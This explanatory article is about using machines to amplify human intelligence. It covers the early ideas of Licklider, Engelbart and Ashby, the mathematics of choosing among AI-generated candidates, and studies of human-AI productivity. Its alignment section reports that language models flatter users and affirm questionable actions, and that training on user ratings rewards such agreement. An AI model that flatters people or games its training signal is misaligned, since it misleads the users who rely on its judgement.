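# Amplifying human intelligence with machine intelligence

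## What does it mean to amplify human intelligence with machines?

Intelligence amplification is the use of machines to increase what people can understand, decide and solve. Many writers call it intelligence augmentation. Artificial intelligence, in the usual sense, is instead meant to do the thinking itself. A spreadsheet amplifies an accountant's intelligence by showing at once how changing one figure affects all the others, so the accountant can think about a budget in ways that were too slow on paper. A program that reads the accounts, sets the budget and pays the bills replaces the accountant's thinking.

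Whether a machine amplifies a person's intelligence depends mostly on how the person uses it. A language model is a program, trained on huge amounts of text, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary words. It can explain a contract to a lawyer who then works out what to advise, or it can write the advice for the lawyer to sign unread. Much real use falls between these.

Drugs and genetic methods, such as embryo selection, are other ways to try to raise human intelligence. They change the brain rather than the tools it uses, and are relevant here only as a comparison.

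### Licklider's interim

The idea is nearly as old as AI research. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960) wanted people and computers to depend on each other about as closely as the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it. The tree cannot reproduce without the insect, and the insect's larva lives and feeds inside the tree. Licklider did not count older machines as symbiosis because they only extended a person's arm or eye. He also excluded the automated systems of his day, where the remaining operators mainly did the jobs that nobody had managed to automate.

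Part of Licklider's case came from an informal study of himself in the spring and summer of 1957. He tracked what he did in the hours he regarded as work, and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think. He spent it searching for information, calculating and plotting graphs. Once he took several hours to convert the results of six experiments into comparable form, and then only a few seconds to see what they meant. He admitted that one person was an inadequate sample. Still, the study suggested a division of labour. People would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, while computers did the routine work between decisions. Computers would also do some diagnosis and pattern-matching, but Licklider gave them "a clearly secondary status" in those tasks.

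Licklider conceded that machines alone would dominate thinking in the distant future. He claimed only that people and computers working together would make the main intellectual advances during "a fairly long interim" before then. A study group on the Air Force's research problems had estimated that machines would do little thinking of military significance on their own before 1980. Licklider reckoned this left five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500".

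### Engelbart's system

Two years later, the engineer Douglas Engelbart (1962) gave the field its fullest early definition in *Augmenting Human Intellect*, a report for the US Air Force. He defined augmenting the intellect as increasing a person's capability to approach a complex problem, understand it well enough for their purpose, and find solutions. He counted gains in speed and quality, as well as grasping or solving what was previously beyond the person. He meant a whole way of working rather than "isolated clever tricks".

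Engelbart's example was an architect working at a screen about three feet on a side, assisted by a computer called the "clerk". The architect sketches an excavation in a hillside, adds walls and floors, and looks at the result from the road above. The clerk calculates that one window will throw strong sunlight onto the roadway between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. The architect makes every design decision but can see far more of the consequences.

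The theory behind Engelbart's example was that people think as part of a system, not with the brain alone. He called it H-LAM/T: a Human using Language, Artifacts and Methodology, in which he is Trained. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language provides the concepts and symbols a person thinks with, methodology is the set of procedures for working on a problem, and training makes the person good at using all of these. Changing one part can alter the rest. Engelbart showed this by tying a pencil to a brick and trying to write with it. His writing was slower and less precise, and hurrying made it larger. He then asked what record-keeping, commerce and long written argument would look like in a civilisation that had only such pencils. He also imagined a better tool, a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, much like a later word processor. Its owner could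 put thoughts down in any order and rearrange them afterwards, and might then take up more complex methods that had been too laborious.

Engelbart at first rejected the phrase "intelligence amplifier", which he traced to the British cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, but later accepted it on the condition that it not imply any attempt to raise "native human intelligence". On his account, the amplified intelligence belongs to the whole system of person, tools and methods. This makes the gain awkward to measure, because someone who loses the computer loses part of the system, and how able that person then is remains an open question. Engelbart's test was whether the system showed more intelligence than an unaided human could. He had little reason to compare it with an unaided computer, because no computer of 1962 could have designed a house.

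According to History of Information's *Douglas Engelbart Issues "Augmenting Human Intellect"*, the report led Licklider, by then at the US defence research agency DARPA, to fund Engelbart's Augmentation Research Center.

### The machine partner in December 2026

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day with several checking programs. Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according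 to *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026). Licklider would have recognised this partnership, although he reserved forming ideas for people. The result only partly meets Engelbart's definition, which covers comprehension as well as solutions. The problem is solved, but Alpöge published no conventional paper explaining the proof, so other mathematicians do not yet fully understand it.

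Machines have also become better at diagnosis. The journalist Eric Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that Microsoft's system was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases. Specialists would be a harder comparison, but "clearly secondary" no longer describes the machine's role in diagnosis.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a study by the evaluation group METR, found that public models' capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. The models' judgement lags behind their coding, where a computer can check the answer automatically. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also had models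 design new tests of AI systems, and that METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. The models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. Today's AI is therefore often better at the task itself than the person working with it, especially where someone can check the answer.

### Augmentation gain, synergy and retained ability

When a person works with an AI, "the AI helped" can mean several things. For example, a doctor might look for tumours on scans with software that marks suspicious spots.

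The augmentation gain is how much better the doctor performs with the software than the same kind of doctor performs without it. Synergy occurs only if the doctor and software together outperform both the doctor alone and the software alone. Retained ability is what the doctor can do without the software after a period of using it. Deskilling is a decline in that ability because the doctor has left the task to the machine.

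The invented figures below give the number of tumours found out of 100, on the assumption that false alarms stay the same throughout.

| Hospital | Doctor alone, at the start | Software alone | Doctor with software | Doctor alone, a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 70 | 90 | 85 | 70 |
| South | 70 | 72 | 80 | 62 |
| East | 70 | 60 | 70 | 78 |

North has an augmentation gain of 15 tumours but no synergy. The software alone would have found five more, because the doctor sometimes overrules a correct mark. South has synergy, since 80 is more than both 70 and 72, but its doctor has become worse at the job and now misses eight tumours that she would once have found. East uses its software to teach the doctor, who reads each scan first and then has the program explain what she missed. The program doesn't improve the results while she uses it, but she is better at the job afterwards.

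So an augmentation gain can occur without synergy, either can occur while retained ability falls, and retained ability can rise without any gain at the time. Synergy always comes with an augmentation gain, because a pair that outperforms both the doctor and the software has outperformed the doctor. Which figure matters depends on the decision. A hospital deciding whether to buy the software for its doctors needs to know the augmentation gain, while one deciding whether a doctor should still look at every scan needs to know if there is synergy. Retained ability becomes urgent when the software fails or someone has to judge whether it is wrong.

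North's pattern is the usual one. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments from 420 papers and found that, on average, people with AI did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The second finding has much less evidence behind it, because only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons included a measurement of the AI by itself. Most of this research therefore cannot show whether the person added anything to the machine. The pooled figures also don't establish what happens to people's skills over time.

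Riva, La Rocca and colleagues (2026), in *When AI performs, what remains?*, argue for assessing a person's skills separately from the performance of the human-AI system, because one can improve while the other declines. Their review includes a real case similar to the invented one at South. After endoscopists at several centres began routinely using AI to spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous, their detection rate in colonoscopies without AI fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was observational, so something other than lost skill may explain the drop. In a contrasting case from the review, customer-support agents kept part of their productivity gains when their AI assistant went down.

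*What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González et al., 2026) points out that a drop in performance when the AI is taken away does not by itself prove that anyone has lost a skill. North's doctor falls from 85 to 70 when she loses the software, but 70 was her score before she started using it. Comparing her with her old score can mislead too, because people improve with practice. If colleagues who spent the same year reading scans unaided rose from 70 to 75, her unchanged 70 is a loss of five points relative to them. A single score can also miss changes in opposite directions. In a medical-training study that the paper re-examines, trainees who had received AI advice later repeated the system's characteristic error when working alone, but were slightly more accurate on the kind of case it had got right.

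### Superintelligence and alignment

A superintelligence, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. Software that reads scans better than any doctor but can do nothing else does not qualify, and neither does a model that proves theorems but cannot design a useful test. The definition does not require a machine, and in a 1993 essay the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge treated amplifying people as another route to superhuman intelligence. As machines approach superintelligence, people who work with them can have a large augmentation gain with little or no synergy. Suppose the scan software found 99 tumours in 100. A doctor who deferred to it completely would have an augmentation gain of 29, the largest yet, but no synergy, because the doctor could improve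 on the software only by catching the last tumour without missing any of the other 99. Vaccaro and colleagues already found larger augmentation gains in experiments where the AI was stronger than the person.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody checks. This is a problem because developers do not write out a modern model's aims line by line. They train it by rewarding outputs that score well, and these can differ from the outputs they want. Flattery is a small example. Riva and colleagues cite research in which language models affirmed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the actions were questionable, and users rated the flattering models as more trustworthy. A developer who trained a model on such ratings would be rewarding agreement along with good advice. The problem becomes more serious as AI systems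 become more capable, because users are less able to tell when an output is wrong. A doctor who finds 70 tumours in 100 cannot confirm the other 29 that the software finds just by looking at the scans. She has to rely on tests of the software, and on its makers having trained it to find tumours rather than just produce reports that doctors like.

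## By what means can a machine add to a person's thinking?

Software that analyses medical scans helps a doctor by pointing out spots she may have missed. A machine can also search for possible answers for a person to choose from, store information, calculate, take over part of a job, criticise a draft, teach, or give someone a new way to picture a problem. These mechanisms differ in whether they can produce an augmentation gain, synergy or better retained ability, and in why they fail.

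### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

W. Ross Ashby based his whole theory on searching and choosing. *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins with social and economic problems that he thought had outgrown human understanding. He argued that looking for a genius would not help much, since tests had found few people with an IQ above 150 and none above 200. He compared this to the Romans hoping to breed stronger slaves. Engines gave a workman about ten thousand times the power of his own muscles, and Ashby reckoned that an intelligence amplifier with the same ratio would give its user an IQ of a million.

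His central claim was that solving a problem means selecting the right answer from all the possible ones. Producing possibilities is easy. A child doodling symbols may write a true equation, but will write false ones just as readily. With some mathematical experience, the child becomes "not more but less productive: he becomes selective".

Ashby argued that a machine can select better than its designer because selection can happen in two stages. The designer selects the machine, and the machine then makes further selections. This was his reply to the objection that a machine can select only what its designer made it select. For example, a gardener picks out a sieve, which then separates the stones from the soil. Power can be amplified in a similar way, as when a stoker shovelling coal keeps a whole factory running although his muscles supply almost none of the power. Ashby measured selection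 in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely options. Someone who knows two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decides to ring Green has made a one-bit selection. The secretary who then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory makes a 15.6-bit selection, because 2 to the power 15.6 is about 50,000.

The textbook *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (Ashby, 1956) applies the same measure to a thermostat. A thermostat that corrects the temperature of a water bath, up or down, 100 times a day makes 36,500 one-bit choices a year. If building it takes 1,000 bits of selection, it returns about 36 times as much in a year. Ashby had also built a device, the Homeostat, which tried random settings from a stock of about 300,000 until its four needles came to rest in the centre. He had not worked out beforehand which settings would do this.

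But bits only measure how many options a selection rules out, not whether the selection was good. The secretary's 15.6 bits are no help if Green is a bad plumber. Krippendorff, in *Intelligence Amplification*, notes that the designer need not know all the alternatives the machine will search, but someone outside the machine still has to set the criterion. Ashby imagined searching for a form of society with fewer than 100,000 people unemployed, fewer than ten violent crimes a week and a minimum income for every family. A government could meet all three criteria by imprisoning unemployed people and paying their families the minimum income.

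### What a larger choice is worth

Language models have made it very easy to generate possibilities. A writer can ask for one opening paragraph or a thousand. How much the extra paragraphs help depends on how good the best one is likely to be and how well the writer can recognise it.

Suppose the paragraphs' quality follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 50 points and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of them score between 40 and 60. On average, the best of 10 is 1.54 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 100 is 2.51, according to Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. For the best of 1,000, the simulation in SAS's *Extreme values* (2019) gives about 3.2, and a formula from Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024) gives 3.24. The best paragraph therefore scores about 65 on average in a set of 10, 75 in a set of 100 and 82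 in a set of 1,000. Going from 10 paragraphs to 100 adds ten points, but the next 900 add only seven.

Those scores assume that the writer always spots the best paragraph. Real ratings also reflect mood and error, so the paragraph she rates highest is usually a good one that she has also overrated. Let ρ be the correlation between her ratings and true quality, where 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect judgement. If quality and ratings are both normal, a paragraph that she rates *r* standard deviations above average is really, on average, ρ*r* above it. The expected gain from taking her favourite is therefore

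gain = ρ × *m* × σ

where *m* is the expected maximum (1.54 for ten candidates) and σ is the standard deviation of quality. A judge with a correlation of 0.5 gets exactly half of what a perfect judge would. Brogden (1949), in *A New Coefficient*, states the rule for choosing job applicants: the correlation equals the share of the possible gain that the selector achieves, provided that quality rises in a straight line with the ratings and both have the same shape of distribution.

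The table gives the average gain, in standard deviations, over a candidate picked at random. The perfect judge's figure for two million candidates also comes from SAS.

| Candidates | Perfect judge | Correlation 0.8 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 2.01 | 1.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 2.59 | 1.62 |
| 2,000,000 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 |

With ten candidates, improving the judge from 0.5 to 0.8 helps about as much as keeping the judge at 0.5 and raising the number of candidates to a hundred. A judge at 0.5 needs two million candidates to do as well as a perfect judge with a hundred. So as candidates become easier to generate, the person's judgement becomes the limit. Her time is also a limit, since reading a thousand paragraphs at two minutes each takes more than 33 hours.

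A moderately good judge also rarely picks the best candidate. In Gwern's simulations, a judge needs a correlation of about 0.91 to have an even chance of picking the best of 100. This hardly matters for an opening paragraph, where the third best would do, but it matters for a problem with only one right answer. Suppose a model solves a hard problem one time in ten, and the person checking accepts 90% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, she accepts nine right ones and nine wrong ones. Whichever of these she submits has an even chance of being right, and another thousand answers wouldn't change that. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives this ceiling and shows the same problem in real data. With enough attempts, a small older model produced at least one right answer to 98% of a set of mathematics problems, but its most common answer was right only about 43%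 of the time.

More candidates can even make the choice worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses cases where right answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more. A right answer usually gets the top score when there are few candidates, but as the number grows, the top score tends to go to an unusually persuasive wrong answer. If right answers average 6 with a standard deviation of 1, and wrong ones average 5 with a standard deviation of 1.4, the paper's approximation puts the point where wrong answers overtake right ones at about 23 candidates. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports a related pattern in answers that an automatic checker had passed. Human experts rechecked them and found 28% wrong in the group where the model had needed the fewest attempts, 35% in the middle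 group, and 49% in the group where it had needed the most.

Using other AI systems as judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Iyengar reports that a third of the wrong answers to one mathematics test fooled at least six of eight AI judges. *Time to REFLECT* (2026) found AI judges less reliable at picking the best of several candidates than at comparing two. The problem largely disappears where a computer can check every step, as Lean does for proofs. The person then only has to check that the theorem is the one she wanted.

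A person can get much more from limited reading time by choosing each part of a work separately. Ashby pointed out that a system with 1,000 components and 100 possible settings for each has 100 to the power 1,000 combinations, but only 100,000 settings to try if each component can be set separately. The same is true of a report whose five sections vary independently in quality and count equally towards the whole. A perfect judge who picks the best of ten versions of each section reads 50 sections and gains 3.4 standard deviations in overall quality, slightly more than from picking the best of 1,000 complete reports. This works less well if the sections depend on each other, as the steps of an argument do.

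Choosing from a machine's suggestions can produce a large augmentation gain for some people. But a writer whose own paragraphs average 70 points would do worse by picking from 100 of the model's if her ratings have a correlation of 0.5 with actual quality, because her pick would be worth about 63. For synergy, her choice must be better than the one the model would have made. For retained ability, choosing gives her practice at judging paragraphs but not at writing them.

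### Memory and calculation

The US Army commissioned ENIAC, an early electronic computer, to calculate artillery firing tables, which had previously taken teams of people weeks or months. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) gives this as an example of outsourcing thought. People can similarly outsource memory to search engines and digital notes.

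How much more work a person can do with a computer depends on how much of the job is routine. Licklider estimated that routine tasks took 85% of his time. If a computer had done all of them instantly, he could have done less than seven times as much work, because the other 15% would have taken as long as before. A person and a computer together do better than either alone as long as the computer cannot do the non-routine part as well as the person can.

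Outsourcing a calculation fails if the person enters the wrong figures. A gunner who misjudges the wind will miss even with an accurate firing table. The person's ability without the machine is unlikely to improve, since they practise the calculation less, and someone who never does it may not notice an absurd result. There is little skill to lose if nobody could do the calculation by hand anyway.

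### Dividing a task

The most direct way to get synergy between a person and an AI is for each to do the part of a job that they do better. Suppose a task has two steps and succeeds only if both are right. The person gets the first step right 90% of the time and the second 60%, while the AI's figures are the other way round. Either alone succeeds 54% of the time, but if each does their stronger step, they succeed 81% of the time.

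A person and a machine can share the work very unequally. In another of Ashby's examples, twenty men cannot keep 2,000 rooms at a steady temperature and humidity by adjusting the controls themselves, but may manage it by maintaining air conditioners. In AI research, models are currently strong at writing code, but METR's staff still had to judge whether the tests the models designed were useful. Iterated amplification, the AI researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for supervising advanced AI, relies on repeatedly dividing questions in this way.

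A division of labour fails if nobody knows who is better at which step, or if information is lost between steps. One bad handover in ten would cut the success rate from 81% to 73%. The advantage also disappears when the AI catches up at the person's step. If the AI got the first step right 95% of the time, it would succeed alone in about 86% of cases, and involving the person would make the result worse.

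By the principle of comparative advantage, a weaker worker is still useful when the stronger one is busy. This gives a firm a reason to keep a person on a task that an AI does better, but only while the AI's time is scarce. That reason disappears if the firm can run another copy of the AI for less than the person's wage. Even while the two divide the work, the person practises only her own step, so her ability at the other may fade.

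### Criticism

A lawyer might write a contract herself, ask a language model which clauses the other side could exploit, and then decide which of the model's objections are sound.

Suppose the contract has 20 faults. The lawyer would find ten by rereading it, and the model would find 12. If their blind spots are unrelated, the model finds six of the ten she missed, and together they catch 16, which is synergy because it is more than either would catch alone. If the model's 12 include all ten of hers, they catch only 12 together. She then has an augmentation gain of two faults but adds nothing to what the model found. The value of a critic therefore depends both on how much it notices and on whether it notices different things from the author.

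Criticism can also raise retained ability, because the lawyer drafts the whole contract herself and then sees what she missed. If she accepts every change without reading it, she learns little and the model's mistakes end up in the contract. Language models also tend to flatter, and a model that praises a weak draft is worse than no critic at all.

### Teaching

Teaching aims mainly at retained ability. A pupil can ask a language model to explain a step in algebra again, set a similar problem, and find the mistake in his answer. He may get no augmentation gain while learning, and synergy doesn't matter if he will later have to work alone.

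What a person learns can also make the other kinds of help more valuable. Ashby's child improved at mathematics by learning to reject false equations, and someone choosing between a model's answers likewise needs to reject wrong ones. If the correlation between their ratings and the answers' quality rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the gain from choosing increases by 60%, however many answers there are.

A model's explanations can be wrong, and a beginner is unlikely to notice. A more common problem is that the model gives the answer before the pupil has tried. A finished exercise looks the same whoever did the thinking, so only a test without the model can show whether the pupil has learned anything.

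### New representations

Ashby's amplifier searches among possibilities that someone has already found a way to describe. Principia Cybernetica Web's *Intelligence* defines intelligence as both drawing appropriate distinctions and choosing between the things distinguished, and notes that Ashby focused mostly on choosing. A machine might also help people draw better distinctions.

Carter and Nielsen argue that transforming thought is a deeper kind of intelligence augmentation than outsourcing it. Words, maps and algebra are "cognitive technologies" that other people invented and we now think with. For example, in 1637 Descartes explained how to express geometry as algebra, which let people find where two curves cross by solving equations.

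Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts. A 64-by-64-pixel image of a letter contains 4,096 values. The tool's model, which James Wexler trained on more than 50,000 fonts, can draw letters from 40 numbers. To make a control for boldness, the tool averages those 40 numbers over several bold fonts and subtracts their average over several ordinary fonts. Adding a little of the difference to any font's numbers makes the font bolder.

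Besides thickening the lines of a capital A, the operation lowers the bar and keeps the enclosed space open. Many professional fonts do the same because it makes them easier to read. Users can create other controls by supplying their own examples, such as fonts with and without serifs. Carter and Nielsen expect people to absorb these operations into their thinking, much as Photoshop users come to think in layers.

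Language models can write a small interactive program on request, so people can try out a representation made for a single problem. Suppose a disease affects 1% of patients, and a test detects 90% of cases but also wrongly flags 9% of healthy people. A doctor could ask for a program that shows 1,000 patients as squares, with a slider for each percentage. Squares light up for the nine sick patients and about 89 healthy ones who test positive, so a patient with a positive result has only about a 9% chance of being ill. The picture gives the doctor an augmentation gain if she would otherwise have guessed much higher. If she later imagines the squares without the screen, her retained ability has risen too. Synergy is possible when she knows something about the patient that the AI doesn't, such as a symptom that makes the disease more likely before the test.

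This mechanism has the least evidence. Carter and Nielsen report no experiment on whether the font tool improved anyone's designs or thinking, and they acknowledge that this kind of success is hard to measure. A good representation may also put people off at first. When the physicist Richard Feynman presented his diagrams of how light and matter interact at a workshop in 1948, he mystified the audience, while Julian Schwinger won immediate acclaim for a more conventional algebraic method. Physicists later judged the diagrams more powerful.

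A representation can also be wrong. The font model often left the tail off a capital Q. In some similar models of faces, adding a smile made the face more feminine, because a larger share of the women than of the men were smiling in the training photographs. Someone who learned to think about faces with such a tool could pick up that mistake and keep making it after they stopped using the tool.

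## Do people perform better with AI than without it?

On average they do, at least on the tasks researchers have tested. The broadest evidence is the October 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people with AI outperformed people without it by an average of 0.53 standard deviations (g = 0.53). If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it.

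In the few comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the person and the AI together scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, perhaps because people often misjudge when to trust the AI.

### A meta-analysis run by AI agents

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. In this one, AI agents did nearly all the work. They started with 1,759 papers from databases and earlier reviews, then followed citations to and from them until they had 15,495 records. They kept 2,403 after reading titles and abstracts, and 420 after reading the full papers. To qualify, a paper had to be peer-reviewed, be in English, and measure how well people did a task both alone and with generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The agents repeat the search on a schedule, so the estimates will change as new papers appear.

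Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves. A model from a different company then checked another 30 at each stage. Its judgments matched 90% of the decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong numbers in the extracted data. The researchers call their own check a sanity check and warn that models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

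A bigger difficulty is that the experiments differ so much. About 93% of the variation in their results reflects real differences between them rather than chance. Some measured speed, others accuracy or creativity, and an improvement of half a standard deviation may be worth far more to an employer on one measure than on another. The average of 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to what AI would do for a particular accountant or nurse.

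People gained more from AI when it was better at the task than they were, when the two divided the work, and when the AI explained its answers. People recruited from online piecework sites gained less than other participants. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested these features one at a time, without correcting for the number of tests, and the features overlap. For example, experiments that divide the work may also use better software or more motivated people.

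The average may also be somewhat too high. Smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when journals reject small studies that find nothing. A standard method for estimating missing studies added none, but leaving out 49 unusual experiments lowered the gain from 0.53 to 0.45 and the shortfall against the better performer from 0.35 to 0.20. The analysis probably also includes few experiments with the newest models, because peer review takes time.

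The same researchers had found much the same pattern with older technology. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 comparisons from experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most used AI that classified or predicted rather than generated content. The augmentation gain was 0.64, but the person and AI together scored 0.23 lower than the better of the two working alone.

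The drop from 0.64 to 0.53 does not show that AI now helps people less, because the margins of error overlap (0.53 to 0.74 for the older figure and 0.45 to 0.61 for the newer one) and almost none of the studies are the same. About 85% of the comparisons in the 2024 analysis involved choosing between fixed options, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or fake. All of its experiments also tested the AI alone, but fewer than one in ten of the newer comparisons did. Still, the lack of a visibly larger average gain is surprising, because AI is now much more capable and both analyses found larger gains where the AI was stronger than the person.

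### Customer support and consulting

In *Generative AI at Work* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a software company that gradually introduced an AI assistant. The assistant suggested replies during live chats, which the agents could use, edit or ignore. Agents resolved 15% more problems per hour on average with it. The company did not choose at random who got the assistant first, so this estimate assumes that the productivity of the early and late groups would have changed in the same way without it.

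In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2023), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues randomly assigned 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work with or without GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. On one set of 18 tasks, which involved inventing and marketing a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed 12.2% more tasks than those without it, worked 25.1% faster and produced work that graders rated more than 40% better.

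The researchers also designed a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Solving it meant noticing details in interview notes that changed the meaning of figures in a spreadsheet. Consultants with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. The "jagged frontier" of the title is the uneven boundary between tasks the AI can do and tasks it can't. Tasks on either side of it may look equally hard to the person using the AI. Today's models can do far more than GPT-4, but their abilities may still be uneven in this way.

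### Developers who thought AI had made them faster

In early 2025 METR ran an experiment in which AI slowed programmers down (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The 16 programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average, and the projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code.

Each programmer in the METR study listed real jobs that needed doing, such as fixing a bug, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI for each job. In studies that count lines of code or finished tasks, AI can raise the count just because it writes longer code or because people split their work into smaller pieces. The METR design avoids this problem because the programmers listed the jobs before they knew which ones they would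 do with AI.

They completed 246 jobs, which took two hours on average. The table compares the effect of allowing AI with the effect people expected.

| Estimate | Change in time with AI allowed |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 38% less |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less |
| Measured result | 19% more |

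A job that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took about 119 with it, but the programmer thought afterwards that it had taken 80. The measured slowdown comes from the times the programmers reported for each job, so they recorded it without noticing. They were reasonably good at predicting which jobs would take longest, but they misjudged the effect of the AI.

Screen recordings suggest that with AI, the programmers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, but also had to write instructions, wait for the AI and check its work. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most said they had to make major changes to its code. The slowdown was larger on tasks they already knew well. The programmers also said the AI lacked the unwritten knowledge they had picked up over years on a project. Becker and colleagues warn that the experiment was too small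 to establish that any one of these factors caused the slowdown.

In an earlier experiment, Peng and colleagues had found that AI made programmers 56% faster. But the task was to build a very basic web server, and the AI's training data probably included a lot of similar code. Becker and colleagues expected a larger benefit on small new projects or unfamiliar code than on the mature projects they studied. The programmers in their study mainly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are far weaker than the models of late 2026.

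### Why the follow-up failed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) explains why the researchers do not trust its results. With AI, the original programmers now took an estimated 18% less time (margin of error from 38% less to 9% more), and the new ones took an estimated 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both results are consistent with AI making no difference.

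The main problem was that programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some jobs because they did not want to risk having to do them without AI. One said he avoided jobs that would take him two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

An experiment can miss a large benefit from AI if participants leave out the tasks it helps with most. Suppose a programmer has ten jobs. Eight take two hours each with or without AI, while the other two each take two hours with AI and 20 without. All ten would take 56 hours without AI and 20 with it, a saving of 64%. If he leaves those two out of the experiment, the remaining eight take 16 hours either way, and the researchers find no effect.

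This had already happened to some extent in the first experiment. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant recalls holding back important or daunting jobs to avoid having to do them without AI. Holding back jobs probably doesn't explain the whole slowdown, since leaving out the jobs where AI helps most would hide a benefit but not make the remaining jobs take longer.

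Timing the work had also become harder. Programmers increasingly used agents, AI systems that carry out a task over many steps on their own, and did other things while the agents worked. If someone supervises three agents for an hour, it's unclear how much of that hour to count toward each job. One participant finished none of the jobs he was supposed to do without AI. METR (2026) concluded that its figures probably understate the benefit and are only very weak evidence of how large it is.

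METR has since tried other approaches. In its pilot *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026), participants all worked on making the same AI-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, assigned at random. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the better model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Because the experiment compares one AI with another, it cannot show how either group would have done without AI.

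METR (2026) examined records of how seven of its technical staff used the coding agent Claude Code in their ordinary work in January 2026. It estimated that they did AI-assisted tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without the agent. METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit on the real benefit because they cover only the tasks that people chose to do with the agent.

### Who gains most, novices or experts?

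Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond found that an AI assistant helped the least skilled and least experienced customer support agents most. These agents resolved about 30% more problems per hour with it, while the most skilled and experienced agents worked slightly faster but slightly less well. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant was trained on the company's past chats, so it could show beginners what good agents already knew.

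In Dell'Acqua's study, consultants who had scored below average on an initial task improved by 43% with AI, compared with 17% for those who had scored above average. Part of that difference would have appeared without any AI, because some people score low on a bad day and tend to do better the next time.

Larger studies of programmers show a similar pattern. In three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers, summarised in *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026), those with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. According to *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026), most of that gain went to junior developers, and senior developers who knew the code well became little or no faster. METR's programmers are an extreme case of this second group because they knew their code extremely well.

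There is less evidence that experts gain more. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, gave 96 Google engineers a complex programming task and found that AI cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. Engineers who normally spent more hours a day on code were faster with AI than those who spent fewer. That suggests practice helps, although engineers who spend more hours coding are not necessarily more skilled.

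Still, we have good reason to expect experts to gain more on some tasks. Someone who can recognise a good answer benefits more from having a hundred to choose from, and a beginner is less likely to spot the kind of mistake that misled the consultants. Beginners should gain most where the AI is usually right and they only need to follow it, while experts should gain most where the AI's work is a mixture of good and bad that somebody has to sort.

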